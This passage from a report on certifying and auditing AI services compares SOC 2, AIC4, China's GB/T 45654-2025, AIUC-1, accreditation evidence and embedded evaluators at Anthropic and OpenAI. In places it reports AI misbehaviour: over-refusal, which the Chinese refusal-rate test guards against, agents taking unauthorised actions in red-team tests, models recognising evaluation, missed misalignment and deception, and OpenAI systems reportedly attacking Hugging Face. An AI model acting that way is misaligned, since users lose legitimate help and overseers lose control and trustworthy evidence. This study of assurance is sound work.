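SOC 2 provides good evidence on some broader safety questions, such as whether strangers could read patients' scans or a dismissed employee could alter the service. A hospital with these concerns should ask for a Type 2 report and read it closely. The report provides only indirect evidence about whether the service misses tumours, much as development records do.

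### Germany's criteria for AI cloud services

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (abbreviated BSI, like the British standards body) brings this kind of audit closer to the model with its *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021). The catalogue sets what the office calls a baseline level of security, which independent auditors can assess. It applies to services that use standard machine-learning methods and improve by training on more data.

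AIC4 builds on C5, the office's catalogue of minimum requirements for every cloud service. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* lists the subjects AIC4 adds: security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias. The criteria cover development, testing and operation. C5 auditors use the same two types of report as SOC 2. *BSI C5*, a page from the audit firm BDO, describes Type 1 as an assessment of design and Type 2 as an assessment of effectiveness over a period.

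In a Type 2 audit of performance controls, the auditor could check whether the scan-reading supplier had set a limit on its miss rate, whether it had measured the rate every month, and what it had done in the month when the rate went over the limit. An ordinary SOC 2 report would probably leave this out. The supplier would still have chosen the limit and measured the rate itself, but the hospital would have an independent opinion on whether the supplier had monitored the rate throughout the period.

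AIC4 dates from February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT. It is better suited to a service that learns to read scans than to a chatbot that will discuss anything. The office has since written separate catalogues for the use of AI in finance and in the federal administration. In *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*, published by the German security firm usd AG, the head of the firm's testing laboratory praises one of them for combining audits with technical security testing. The firm sells both, but the combination is sensible because an auditor can find that a safeguard was never tested, and a tester can then check whether it works.

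### Measured output in China's GB/T 45654-2025

China has taken a more direct approach by putting a pass mark in the standard. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, sets safety requirements for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters include universities, government bodies and companies whose services have to meet it, such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek.

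Some of its requirements concern the service users receive. The provider must give users a convenient way to opt out of having their input used as training data, for example through a menu option no more than four clicks from the main screen. It must also publish the service's limitations, provide a way to complain and set a time limit for handling complaints. An outsider can check most of this by using the app.

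To pass, at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. The list starts with political content, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, and also covers violence, discrimination, copyright infringement and harm to other people's health, privacy or reputation. The last two risks, inaccurate content and content that fails to help the user, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information and psychological counselling.

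An appendix describes how to test this. The tester builds banks of questions, updates them at least monthly and draws random samples from them.

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 | 1,000 answers checked by people, and 1,000 checked with keywords or classification software | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
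| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything. Such a model would score perfectly on the first two tests but fail the third, which allows at most 15 refusals in 300 questions. The main text of the standard requires the 90% figure. The sample sizes and the two refusal rates appear only in the appendix, which is for reference, so a provider could presumably defend a different method.

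For example, a chatbot that answers the public's health questions must give acceptable answers to 900 of a sample of 1,000 questions, so it can give 100 bad answers and still pass. The question bank concentrates on risky subjects, so this does not mean that one in ten of the chatbot's everyday answers may be bad. A chatbot that would give acceptable answers to 89% of all the questions the bank represents falls short of the standard, but it still has about a one in six chance of passing on a single sample.

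The mix of questions affects the score more than chance does. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130, so in a bank of 2,000 the tester can distribute the other 870 freely. Such a bank could contain as few as 40 questions on whether answers are accurate and helpful, and a sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of them. The health chatbot could get all 20 wrong and lose only two percentage points. A hospital considering recommending it to patients should ask for the score on each risk separately.

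The test also measures slightly different content from what users see, because the standard defines model-generated content as the model's original output, before any other processing. Many services filter that output. The filter may remove bad answers that count against the model in the test, so users might receive better answers than the score suggests. But if a filter removed a necessary warning from an answer about medicines, the score would not change.

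Despite these weaknesses, the result is direct evidence about the AI system, which SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 20000-1 do not provide. Two testers could run the same questions on the same model and argue about the answers. However, the evidence covers only the 31 listed risks, none of which is specifically about help with hacking or about a model taking actions its user did not authorise. Testers ask questions and judge the replies, a method that suits a chatbot better than a system that can spend money.

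### AIUC-1 for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as issuing refunds or changing records, without a person approving each one. AIUC-1 is a private standard for agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up. It combines the two kinds of evidence. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

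AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, states that external auditors assess the controls, while AIUC itself carries out the technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the results. The certificate is valid for 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, which sells customer-service agents. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says that third parties must test at least every three months for harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's intended purpose and unsafe use of tools.

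AIUC gives the example of an agent that might pay a refund without authority. An auditor would look at the settings that restrict the agent's payment tools, any transaction limits, and the records of what the agent did. A tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. Using both checks is more informative than using either alone, because settings that look correct may still fail when a customer words a request cleverly, and a test that finds no failures is more convincing if the auditor has seen settings that could have prevented them.

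AIUC also insures agents and has investors who expect a return. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the company raised $15 million in a first round led by Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. The other investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic. By September 2026 the company had raised $40 million, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026).

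AIUC therefore writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the companies whose debt they rated. AIUC also works with clients before the audit. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a four-to-eight-week process in which AIUC's team first looks for gaps in the client's controls and then helps the client close them. A certifier working under ISO/IEC 42006 could not give such help to a company it was going to certify.

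The founders reply that insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict, because it would lose money if certified agents caused damage. This argument is reasonable for losses that a customer can see and claim for, such as a wrong refund, but much weaker for harm that nobody traces to the agent, since no claim would follow. AIUC discloses its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can lead to "correlated false confidence".

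AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, according to Zeltser, so the seller decides which agent to submit, and with which tools and data. The seller also chooses the auditor, and paperwork alone can satisfy some controls on safety and society. A buyer should ask which agent and model version the testers examined, and what they tried to make it do.

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the well-established AICPA. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two are offering what they call the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the review as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. These standards fit together quite well, because SOC 2 covers the company's general controls and AIUC-1 adds tests of the agent. However, the review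 is described as covering business risk, and a patient's interests can differ from those of the business that deploys the agent.

### When the model behind the service changes

Suppose the scan-reading supplier replaces its model in March, halfway through the period of a SOC 2 Type 2 report. The auditor treats the replacement like any other change and, if it falls in the sample, checks that engineers tested and approved it as the procedure requires. The report can be accurate even if the new model performs worse than the old one, because it describes how the supplier handles changes without measuring the effect of each one.

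Measured results go out of date faster. A score of 93% under GB/T 45654-2025 applies only to the model that was tested. The standard therefore requires providers to have a procedure for repeating their safety assessment in-house after important updates, and its appendix directs assessors to look for the record of each one. It does not define which updates are important. A provider that retrains its model every fortnight could treat each change as minor, even though ten together might change the service a great deal.

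AIUC-1 limits the age of the evidence by setting a date for the next test. But if a service changed its model every two weeks, customers would use about six versions between quarterly tests. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results.

Retesting after every important change would be better than retesting on a fixed schedule. AIUC recommends this to financial institutions and lists many possible triggers, including a new model or model version, different instructions or filters, access to new tools or data, higher spending limits, and use by a different group of customers. It suggests repeating only the tests that the change could affect, which keeps the cost down. ISO/IEC 17065 also has a clause on changes affecting certification. Any such rule depends on the provider reporting the change.

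The hospital can check for changes in the service without waiting to be told about them. Every month, it can send the same few hundred of its own scans, with known answers, through the service and compare the results with the previous month's. Because the scans stay the same, even a handful of different readings would show that the service had changed. The contract should forbid the supplier to train on these scans, because the service might otherwise learn the answers.

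### Website seals and hospital accreditation

Researchers have compared certified and uncertified providers of some older services, and the results should make buyers cautious. TRUSTe was an American company whose seal told visitors that a website met its privacy standards. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman identified which of about half a million popular websites carried the seal. He then compared sites with and without it using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically downloaded websites' software to look for spyware and signed up with fresh email addresses to see how much spam arrived.

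SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe sites as untrustworthy, more than twice the 2.5% rate among the others. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, where there are more opportunities for misconduct. Edelman attributes it to adverse selection. A dubious shop gains much more from a seal than an honest, well-known one, so if the certifier doesn't check carefully, dubious shops will apply and get certified. Sites certified by the Better Business Bureau's more selective rival programme were slightly more trustworthy than average.

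TRUSTe's seal concerned privacy policies, whereas SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware, but a visitor who took the seal to mean that the site was safe could still have been misled. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped its annual review of certified sites more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, while telling the public that it reviewed them every year. Websites change constantly, as AI services do, so a seal soon becomes out of date without regular reviews.

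Hospitals offer a more careful comparison. American hospitals can meet the conditions for treating patients under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, either by paying a private body for accreditation or by having a state agency inspect them. Accreditation in this industry is a judgement on the hospital itself, so it corresponds to certification in AI. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam et al., 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that relied on state inspections. It used the records of more than 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over, admitted for 15 common medical conditions or 6 common types of surgery, and adjusted the results for how ill the patients were.

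Among the medical patients, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected hospitals. The 0.4-percentage-point difference (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.8) did not meet the study's preset threshold for statistical significance. The death rate after surgery was 2.4% in both groups. Fewer medical patients at accredited hospitals were readmitted within 30 days (22.4% against 23.2%), but patients rated their experience slightly higher at state-inspected hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, the largest and best known of the private accreditors, did no better on deaths or readmissions than those accredited by its competitors.

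Lam and colleagues compared two kinds of inspection, so their study does not show what would happen without inspection. The hospitals also differed in size and location, and adjusting for patients' illnesses may not fully remove the effects of those differences. But the study covered millions of patients, so a large advantage from private accreditation would very likely have shown up. A patient choosing between two hospitals would have learned more from their death rates than from their accreditation certificates.

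## Standards for those who test, audit and certify AI

Testing software, auditing management systems and issuing certificates are services too, and their quality varies between assessors. Two suppliers of scan-reading software could give a hospital identical certificates even if one certifier had checked the supplier's records thoroughly and the other had barely looked at them. ISO and IEC therefore publish standards for assessors, and accreditation bodies judge assessors against them. Two of these standards cover certifiers, and separate ones cover laboratories, inspectors and bodies that check other people's claims.

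### Laboratories, inspectors and verifiers

ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to have competent staff, suitable equipment and impartial decisions. Before a laboratory uses a published test method, it must show that it can perform the method properly. If it designs its own method, or uses a published one for a new purpose, it must also validate the method by showing that it suits the intended use. The laboratory must evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements and monitor the quality of its results, for example by testing the same item as other laboratories and comparing results.

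The most important piece of equipment for a laboratory that tests scan-reading software is a set of scans with known answers. The laboratory needs to know who labelled the scans, how often the labellers disagreed and whether the software's developer could have used the same scans in training.

ISO/IEC 17020 applies to inspection, which often relies more on professional judgement than on measurement. An inspector might watch radiologists at work and judge whether they have enough time to question the software's output. Another inspector could reasonably disagree, so the standard focuses on whether inspectors are competent, independent and consistent.

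ISO/IEC 17029 covers validation and verification bodies, which confirm claims. Verification checks claims about what has already happened, such as a supplier's claim that its software missed 3% of tumours last year. Validation checks claims about intended future use, such as that the software will miss no more than 3% of tumours at a new hospital. Someone who did not carry out the work must review it before the body issues its statement. The supplier chooses what to claim, so a verifier could correctly confirm the 3% figure even if the software also raised false alarms on a third of healthy patients.

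Before accrediting any of these bodies, assessors from an accreditation body examine the applicant's procedures and records, interview its staff and watch them work. They return at intervals to check again. As with certifiers, the hospital should check what the accreditation covers. A laboratory's accreditation might cover only the electrical safety of scanners.

An accredited laboratory can still run a poor test. Suppose it runs the software on 300 scans with tumours, all more than 20 millimetres across, and the software misses three. The laboratory reports a miss rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. If half the tumours at the hospital are much smaller, and the software misses 20% of those, the hospital will see a miss rate of about 10.5%. This is outside the confidence interval because the interval only accounts for chance variation in a sample of large tumours.

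The laboratory might have followed its method perfectly. ISO/IEC 17025 requires it to tell the customer when it considers the requested method inappropriate or out of date, but the customer here is the supplier, so the hospital might never hear of the warning. The hospital should therefore read the description of the test before the result.

### Three ways to vouch for an assessor

More than 524 companies sell AI assurance in Britain, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), and they added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The government admits that the quality of their services is unclear. It cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. It considered three ways to help customers find a good provider:

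- certify or register individuals who have the necessary skills
- certify the processes that providers use, such as a bias audit or a performance test
- accredit the firms that provide assurance

None of these would certify an AI system. The government says that certifying AI products is outside the roadmap's scope, and that its proposals would complement any product scheme that emerged. The hospital might have better reasons to trust an auditor, but it would still have to ask what the auditor had examined.

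The government's example of process certification is a service from BSI, the British standards body, that assesses algorithms, models and datasets to verify that an AI system performs as intended. BSI uses ISO/IEC 24027 to standardise how it measures bias. The government suggests that future certification against ISO/IEC 24027 could show that providers' methods are consistent and repeatable. However, the document is a technical report and sets no requirements, so someone would have to write requirements before providers could be certified.

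The government decided to start with individuals because it thought the market was too young for process certification or the accreditation of assurance firms. Best practice is still changing, so certifying a process could suggest a consensus that does not exist and make the process harder to update. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, a long-established scheme for the security of computer products, it took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. Assurance firms offer such varied services that one set of accreditation requirements would be hard to write, and there are still few standards for accredited firms to certify against.

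People's skills are more adaptable than a certified process, because an auditor who understands statistics, machine learning and the law can learn a new test when the old one becomes useless. But the government thought it might be too early to set up a regulated professional body, since nobody had agreed which skills an AI auditor needs. Providers were relying on in-house training because suitable courses were scarce or expensive.

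A consortium began this work in June 2026. BCS, the professional body for IT, chairs it with government support, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). In its first year, the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, set out the skills each assurance role requires, and list the information providers need from clients. Certification of individuals would come later, probably beginning with AI auditors.

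techUK, a trade association for technology companies, leads the consortium's industry advisory group. Companies that build AI know which records exist and which would be dangerous to share, so their advice on access is worth having. They would also benefit from a short list of information that auditors may request.

In September 2025, UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, was running a project to accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Seven certifiers, including BSI, LRQA, ISOQAR and Schellman, were close to completing the process, and 12 more were applying. UKAS had set up a technical committee to define good certification in this field, hired specialists and begun observing certifiers' audits in Britain, the United States, China and India.

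A certifier may be accredited by a body in another country, so a certificate without UKAS's mark may still be accredited. The hospital can look up certifiers in UKAS's CertCheck database. It should also check when the certifier was accredited, because an accreditation granted this year does not mean that anyone watched the certifier's audits two years ago.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Qualified assessors can still give false reports if their clients want them to. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories likely to cause heavy pollution must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. The rules already included most of the safeguards that a professional body might propose. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify it every two years. A team could audit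 at most 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their licence for inaccurate reports.

The regulator, the auditors and the factories agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and some said they could get a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. For most factories, this was less than the cost of taking the measurements and having a laboratory analyse them, so some auditors were presumably making up readings.

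Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly chose half of them for a reform. At those factories:

- the researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit
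- an independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings
- in the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how accurate those visits showed the readings to be

Near the end of the experiment, the same agencies repeated readings at a sample of the other factories, where the repeat readings did not affect the auditors' pay. At these factories, 29% of the audit reports falsely put a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below it, perhaps because these looked more believable than excellent ones. Under the reform, the share of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

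In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories in the reform group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved these for serious violations.

Duflo and colleagues found that even auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the reform. These auditors had the same degrees and licences in both cases, so the difference came from how they were assigned, paid and checked. This is a serious problem for a policy that begins by certifying individuals. A certificate of competence might stop people who cannot measure bias from selling bias audits, but it does little to protect a competent auditor from a client who will hire someone else next year.

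The experiment does not show which part of the reform mattered most, because every factory in the reform group received all the parts together. Weaker, non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped. Pollution audits are also easier to check than most audits of AI governance, because a second team can return within a couple of weeks and measure the same chimney. A second team has much less to measure when checking a certifier's opinion that managers are committed to responsible AI.

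Tests of AI systems are easier to repeat than management-system audits. The owner of a certification scheme for scan-reading software could assign laboratories at random, pay them from a common fund and have another laboratory repeat a fifth of the tests on the same version of the software. Suppliers would still pay for the tests through the fund, but they could not choose a laboratory with a reputation for generous results. For management-system audits, the scheme's owner could at least send a second auditor to check whether the records the first auditor sampled existed and supported the findings.

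Fabrication also happens in better-regulated professions. In May 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the accounting firm BF Borgers with failings in audits and reviews included in more than 1,500 company filings. According to the commission, staff copied documents from earlier audits, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm and its owner settled for a total of $14 million and accepted permanent bans from practising before the commission as accountants.

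Those were financial audits, but accounting firms also write SOC 2 reports, and a customer cannot tell from a well-written report whether the auditor did the work. The hospital can look for clues, such as test descriptions that do not fit the supplier's system or wording identical to that in another supplier's report. If it finds any, it should ask the auditor to explain them, since repeated wording can also come from a standard template.

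### What assessors are allowed to see

Honest auditors can still miss a problem if the client controls what they see. British assurance providers told the government they often struggled to get information. Some clients feared losing commercial secrets, and others had not kept the records or did not realise that their systems posed risks. The UK government describes levels of access that range from relevant documents alone to the model's inner workings.

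A certifier auditing against ISO/IEC 42001 usually works near the documentary end of this range, using interviews and samples of records. These are enough to show whether a developer has a procedure for reporting dangerous behaviour and whether staff use it, but they probably won't reveal dangerous behaviour that the staff never noticed.

Ordinary tests of a finished model also have gaps. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, describes three in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Severe harm may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company monitors every use of it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. As a tester, Apollo has an interest in more access, but its point about procedures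 is hard to dispute. Management-system auditors also examine such procedures, usually without access to the model.

Pressure for deeper access grew in 2026 after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring in embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, were now working with "employee-like access". Anthropic said evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

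Anthropic gave six METR staff equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although developers have given it free access to models. Its assessments therefore avoid the direct payment that caused trouble in Gujarat, but METR still depends on developers for access. A developer that disliked its findings could decline to invite it back.

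OpenAI's programme, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026, gives METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire each a particular subject. METR, for instance, is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would not normally attempt this.

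Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the terms of its access to OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a few models, their unedited written reasoning and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

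Critics argue that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised exactly that level of access in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees not already approved.

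OpenAI's remark about standards is mostly fair, but work on them has begun. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, and Transluce plans to use it to document the limits on its pilot. This documentation would help readers tell whether an assessor found no problem or was not allowed to look for one.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme as a voluntary step with credible partners, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Describing an assessor as "embedded" therefore does not establish how independent it is.

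### Rights to publish and rights to redact

A certification audit report normally stays between the certifier and its client, and the public sees only the certificate. Embedded assessors expect to publish their findings, but the developers can remove some of the evidence.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 audit | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What assessors examine | Documents, records and interviews | Internal tools and non-public information, with employee-like access | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
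| Payment | The client pays | None | None; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| What the public receives | A certificate | A report | A report on released models only |
| What the company can withhold | The audit report | Non-public information in the report | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. METR had already criticised the company in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

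This kind of review closely resembles the work that ISO/IEC 17029 describes, because the assessor starts from a company's claim and checks whether the evidence supports it. METR explained that Anthropic's claim was probably true but that the argument for it was poor. A certificate could hardly have conveyed this result, because it could only have recorded whether the claim was acceptable.

Deeper access also lets an assessor compare a company's public statements with its internal beliefs. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of Anthropic's report, which METR read, expressed less certainty, with a central estimate just below two and a note that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's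 indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but said the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public could not check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern in a report about speeding up AI research. METR was free to state its main conclusions, disclose that material had been redacted and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

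Apollo Research, which assesses OpenAI, has similar protection with some tighter limits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

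The restriction on Transluce is harder to offset. If Transluce finds serious deception in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, it cannot publish the result. It will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public would then depend on that committee to act.

Where secrecy is justified, a second team could examine the same unredacted evidence and publish whether it agrees with the first team. This would work much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, and the company would not have to reveal anything useful to competitors.

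## How the law treats each type of certificate

Embedded assessors examine frontier models at the developers' invitation, and most suppliers seek certificates because customers ask for them. A legislature can make an assessment compulsory, or give a company some protection in court for meeting a standard. Either way, it has to choose what the assessment covers, and the EU and several American states have chosen differently. For example, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might help a company defend itself in Texas but give it no formal advantage under the EU's AI Act.

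### High-risk AI as a regulated product

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them and put them on the market under their own names. A system can be high-risk because it belongs to a kind of product that EU safety law already covers, or because it is used for one of the purposes listed in the Act's Annex III. The hospital could easily own both kinds. Its scan-reading software is normally a medical device, which EU safety law covers, and software that ranks applicants for nursing jobs is on the Annex III list.

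*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* notes that the Act, unlike the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the EU's other digital laws, draws on the rules for product safety. Under those rules, which also cover toys and lifts, the legislature sets broad requirements and standards bodies write the technical details. The manufacturer then shows that the product conforms and puts the CE mark on it.

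The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are mainly in Articles 9 to 15. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) lists them as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Some of these concern the provider's work, but the provider has to meet them for each high-risk system it sells. The requirements are also broad. For example, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't specify how many tumours a system that reads medical scans may miss.

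Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the detail by translating legal requirements into technical specifications, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it. The Commission requests a standard, one of the three recognised European standards bodies writes it, and the Commission then decides whether to publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Once the reference is published, a system that conforms to the standard is presumed under Article 40 to meet the requirements that the standard covers. Lawyers call this the presumption of conformity.

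Because of the presumption, an authority that objects to a system whose provider followed the standard has to explain what is wrong. A provider that does not follow the standard may still sell its system, but has to persuade the authorities that its own solution is good enough. The presumption covers only the standard's subject, so following a standard on logging creates no presumption about accuracy. The authorities can also act against a system that meets every requirement but turns out to be dangerous.

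### Who checks the system

Article 17 also sets requirements for the provider's organisation. Every provider of a high-risk system must have a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents, among other subjects. The provider also needs a strategy for complying with the Act, including a way of handling changes to the AI system. A supplier of medical software already has a quality system under medical-device law and may add these subjects to it.

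The Act then sets out two assessment routes, both of which cover the organisation and the system. Under Annex VI, the provider itself verifies that its quality system complies with Article 17, checks the system's technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that the development work and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. Most Annex III systems take this route, including software that ranks job applicants, so the CE mark on such software will usually mean that the supplier assessed its own work.

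Annex VII requires an assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. The notified body audits the quality system and examines the technical documentation of each AI system. Where relevant, it gets access to the training and test data. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. In some circumstances, it can also ask for access to the trained model. If a system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again.

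A notified body working under Annex VII can obtain direct evidence about an AI system, which an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor normally does not seek. But it starts from the provider's documents and need not test every system. Its certificate can last four years for Annex III systems and five for regulated products. That is a long time for software, so the Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and described in the original documentation do not count as substantial.

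The scan-reading software goes through the assessment that medical-device law already requires, instead of following either route in full. The assessor checks the AI Act's requirements as part of that assessment. TÜV Rheinland had this kind of role in the PIP case, so the Act relies on an arrangement that has already shown weaknesses in Europe, although medical-device rules are now stricter.

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, have a special rule. Their providers may choose the Annex VI self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, they need a notified body. An experiment by Autischer and colleagues shows how much this could matter. They rebuilt a program that recognises emotions in faces, originally part of an interactive art installation, so that they could put it through a complete self-assessment. They took their criteria from a catalogue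 by Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and covered two of its six dimensions, reliability and fairness.

The first version failed because its data held too little information about people's age, race and other characteristics to assess fairness. The team adapted the data, retrained the model and improved its accuracy, and the new version met the criteria. Autischer and colleagues found that testing the model revealed problems that a document review alone could have missed, which is a good argument for testing even without outside oversight. They still conclude that their exercise cannot replace compliance with the Act. The Act classes emotion recognition as biometrics, so a commercial provider would need assessment by a notified body until the relevant harmonised standards exist.

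Notified bodies were also slow to appear. The AIQI Consortium, an industry group, knew of none when it wrote its undated *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, because most member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would designate them.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption

Formally, Article 40 does not apply to ISO/IEC 42001 because the Commission has not cited the standard in the Official Journal. A supplier may use the certificate as part of its evidence, but the authorities do not have to presume anything from it.

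The Commission could remove that obstacle by citing ISO/IEC 42001, but it would still be the wrong standard for the purpose. The AIQI Consortium explains that it focuses on an organisation's practices, whereas the Act targets the development and deployment of individual AI systems. Autischer and colleagues say that certification does not automatically mean compliance.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a supplier that has decided to accept 12 missed tumours in every 100 can still pass its audit. The AI Act doesn't set a lower number, but under the Act an authority can decide that 12 is not an appropriate level of accuracy for cancer-detection software and order the supplier to fix or withdraw it, even if the supplier considers the risk acceptable.

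The two documents have a lot in common. In *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, Pötsch (2024) considers ISO/IEC 42001 a foundation for the Act's duties on risk and quality management, but says it does not cover all the EU's requirements. Pötsch proposed that Germany's information-security office write a national standard that adds the Act's requirements to the structure of ISO/IEC 42001. A supplier that already has document control, internal audits and a process for correcting faults has done a fair amount of the work for Article 17, whatever the legal status of its certificate.

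### EN 18286 and its unfinished companions

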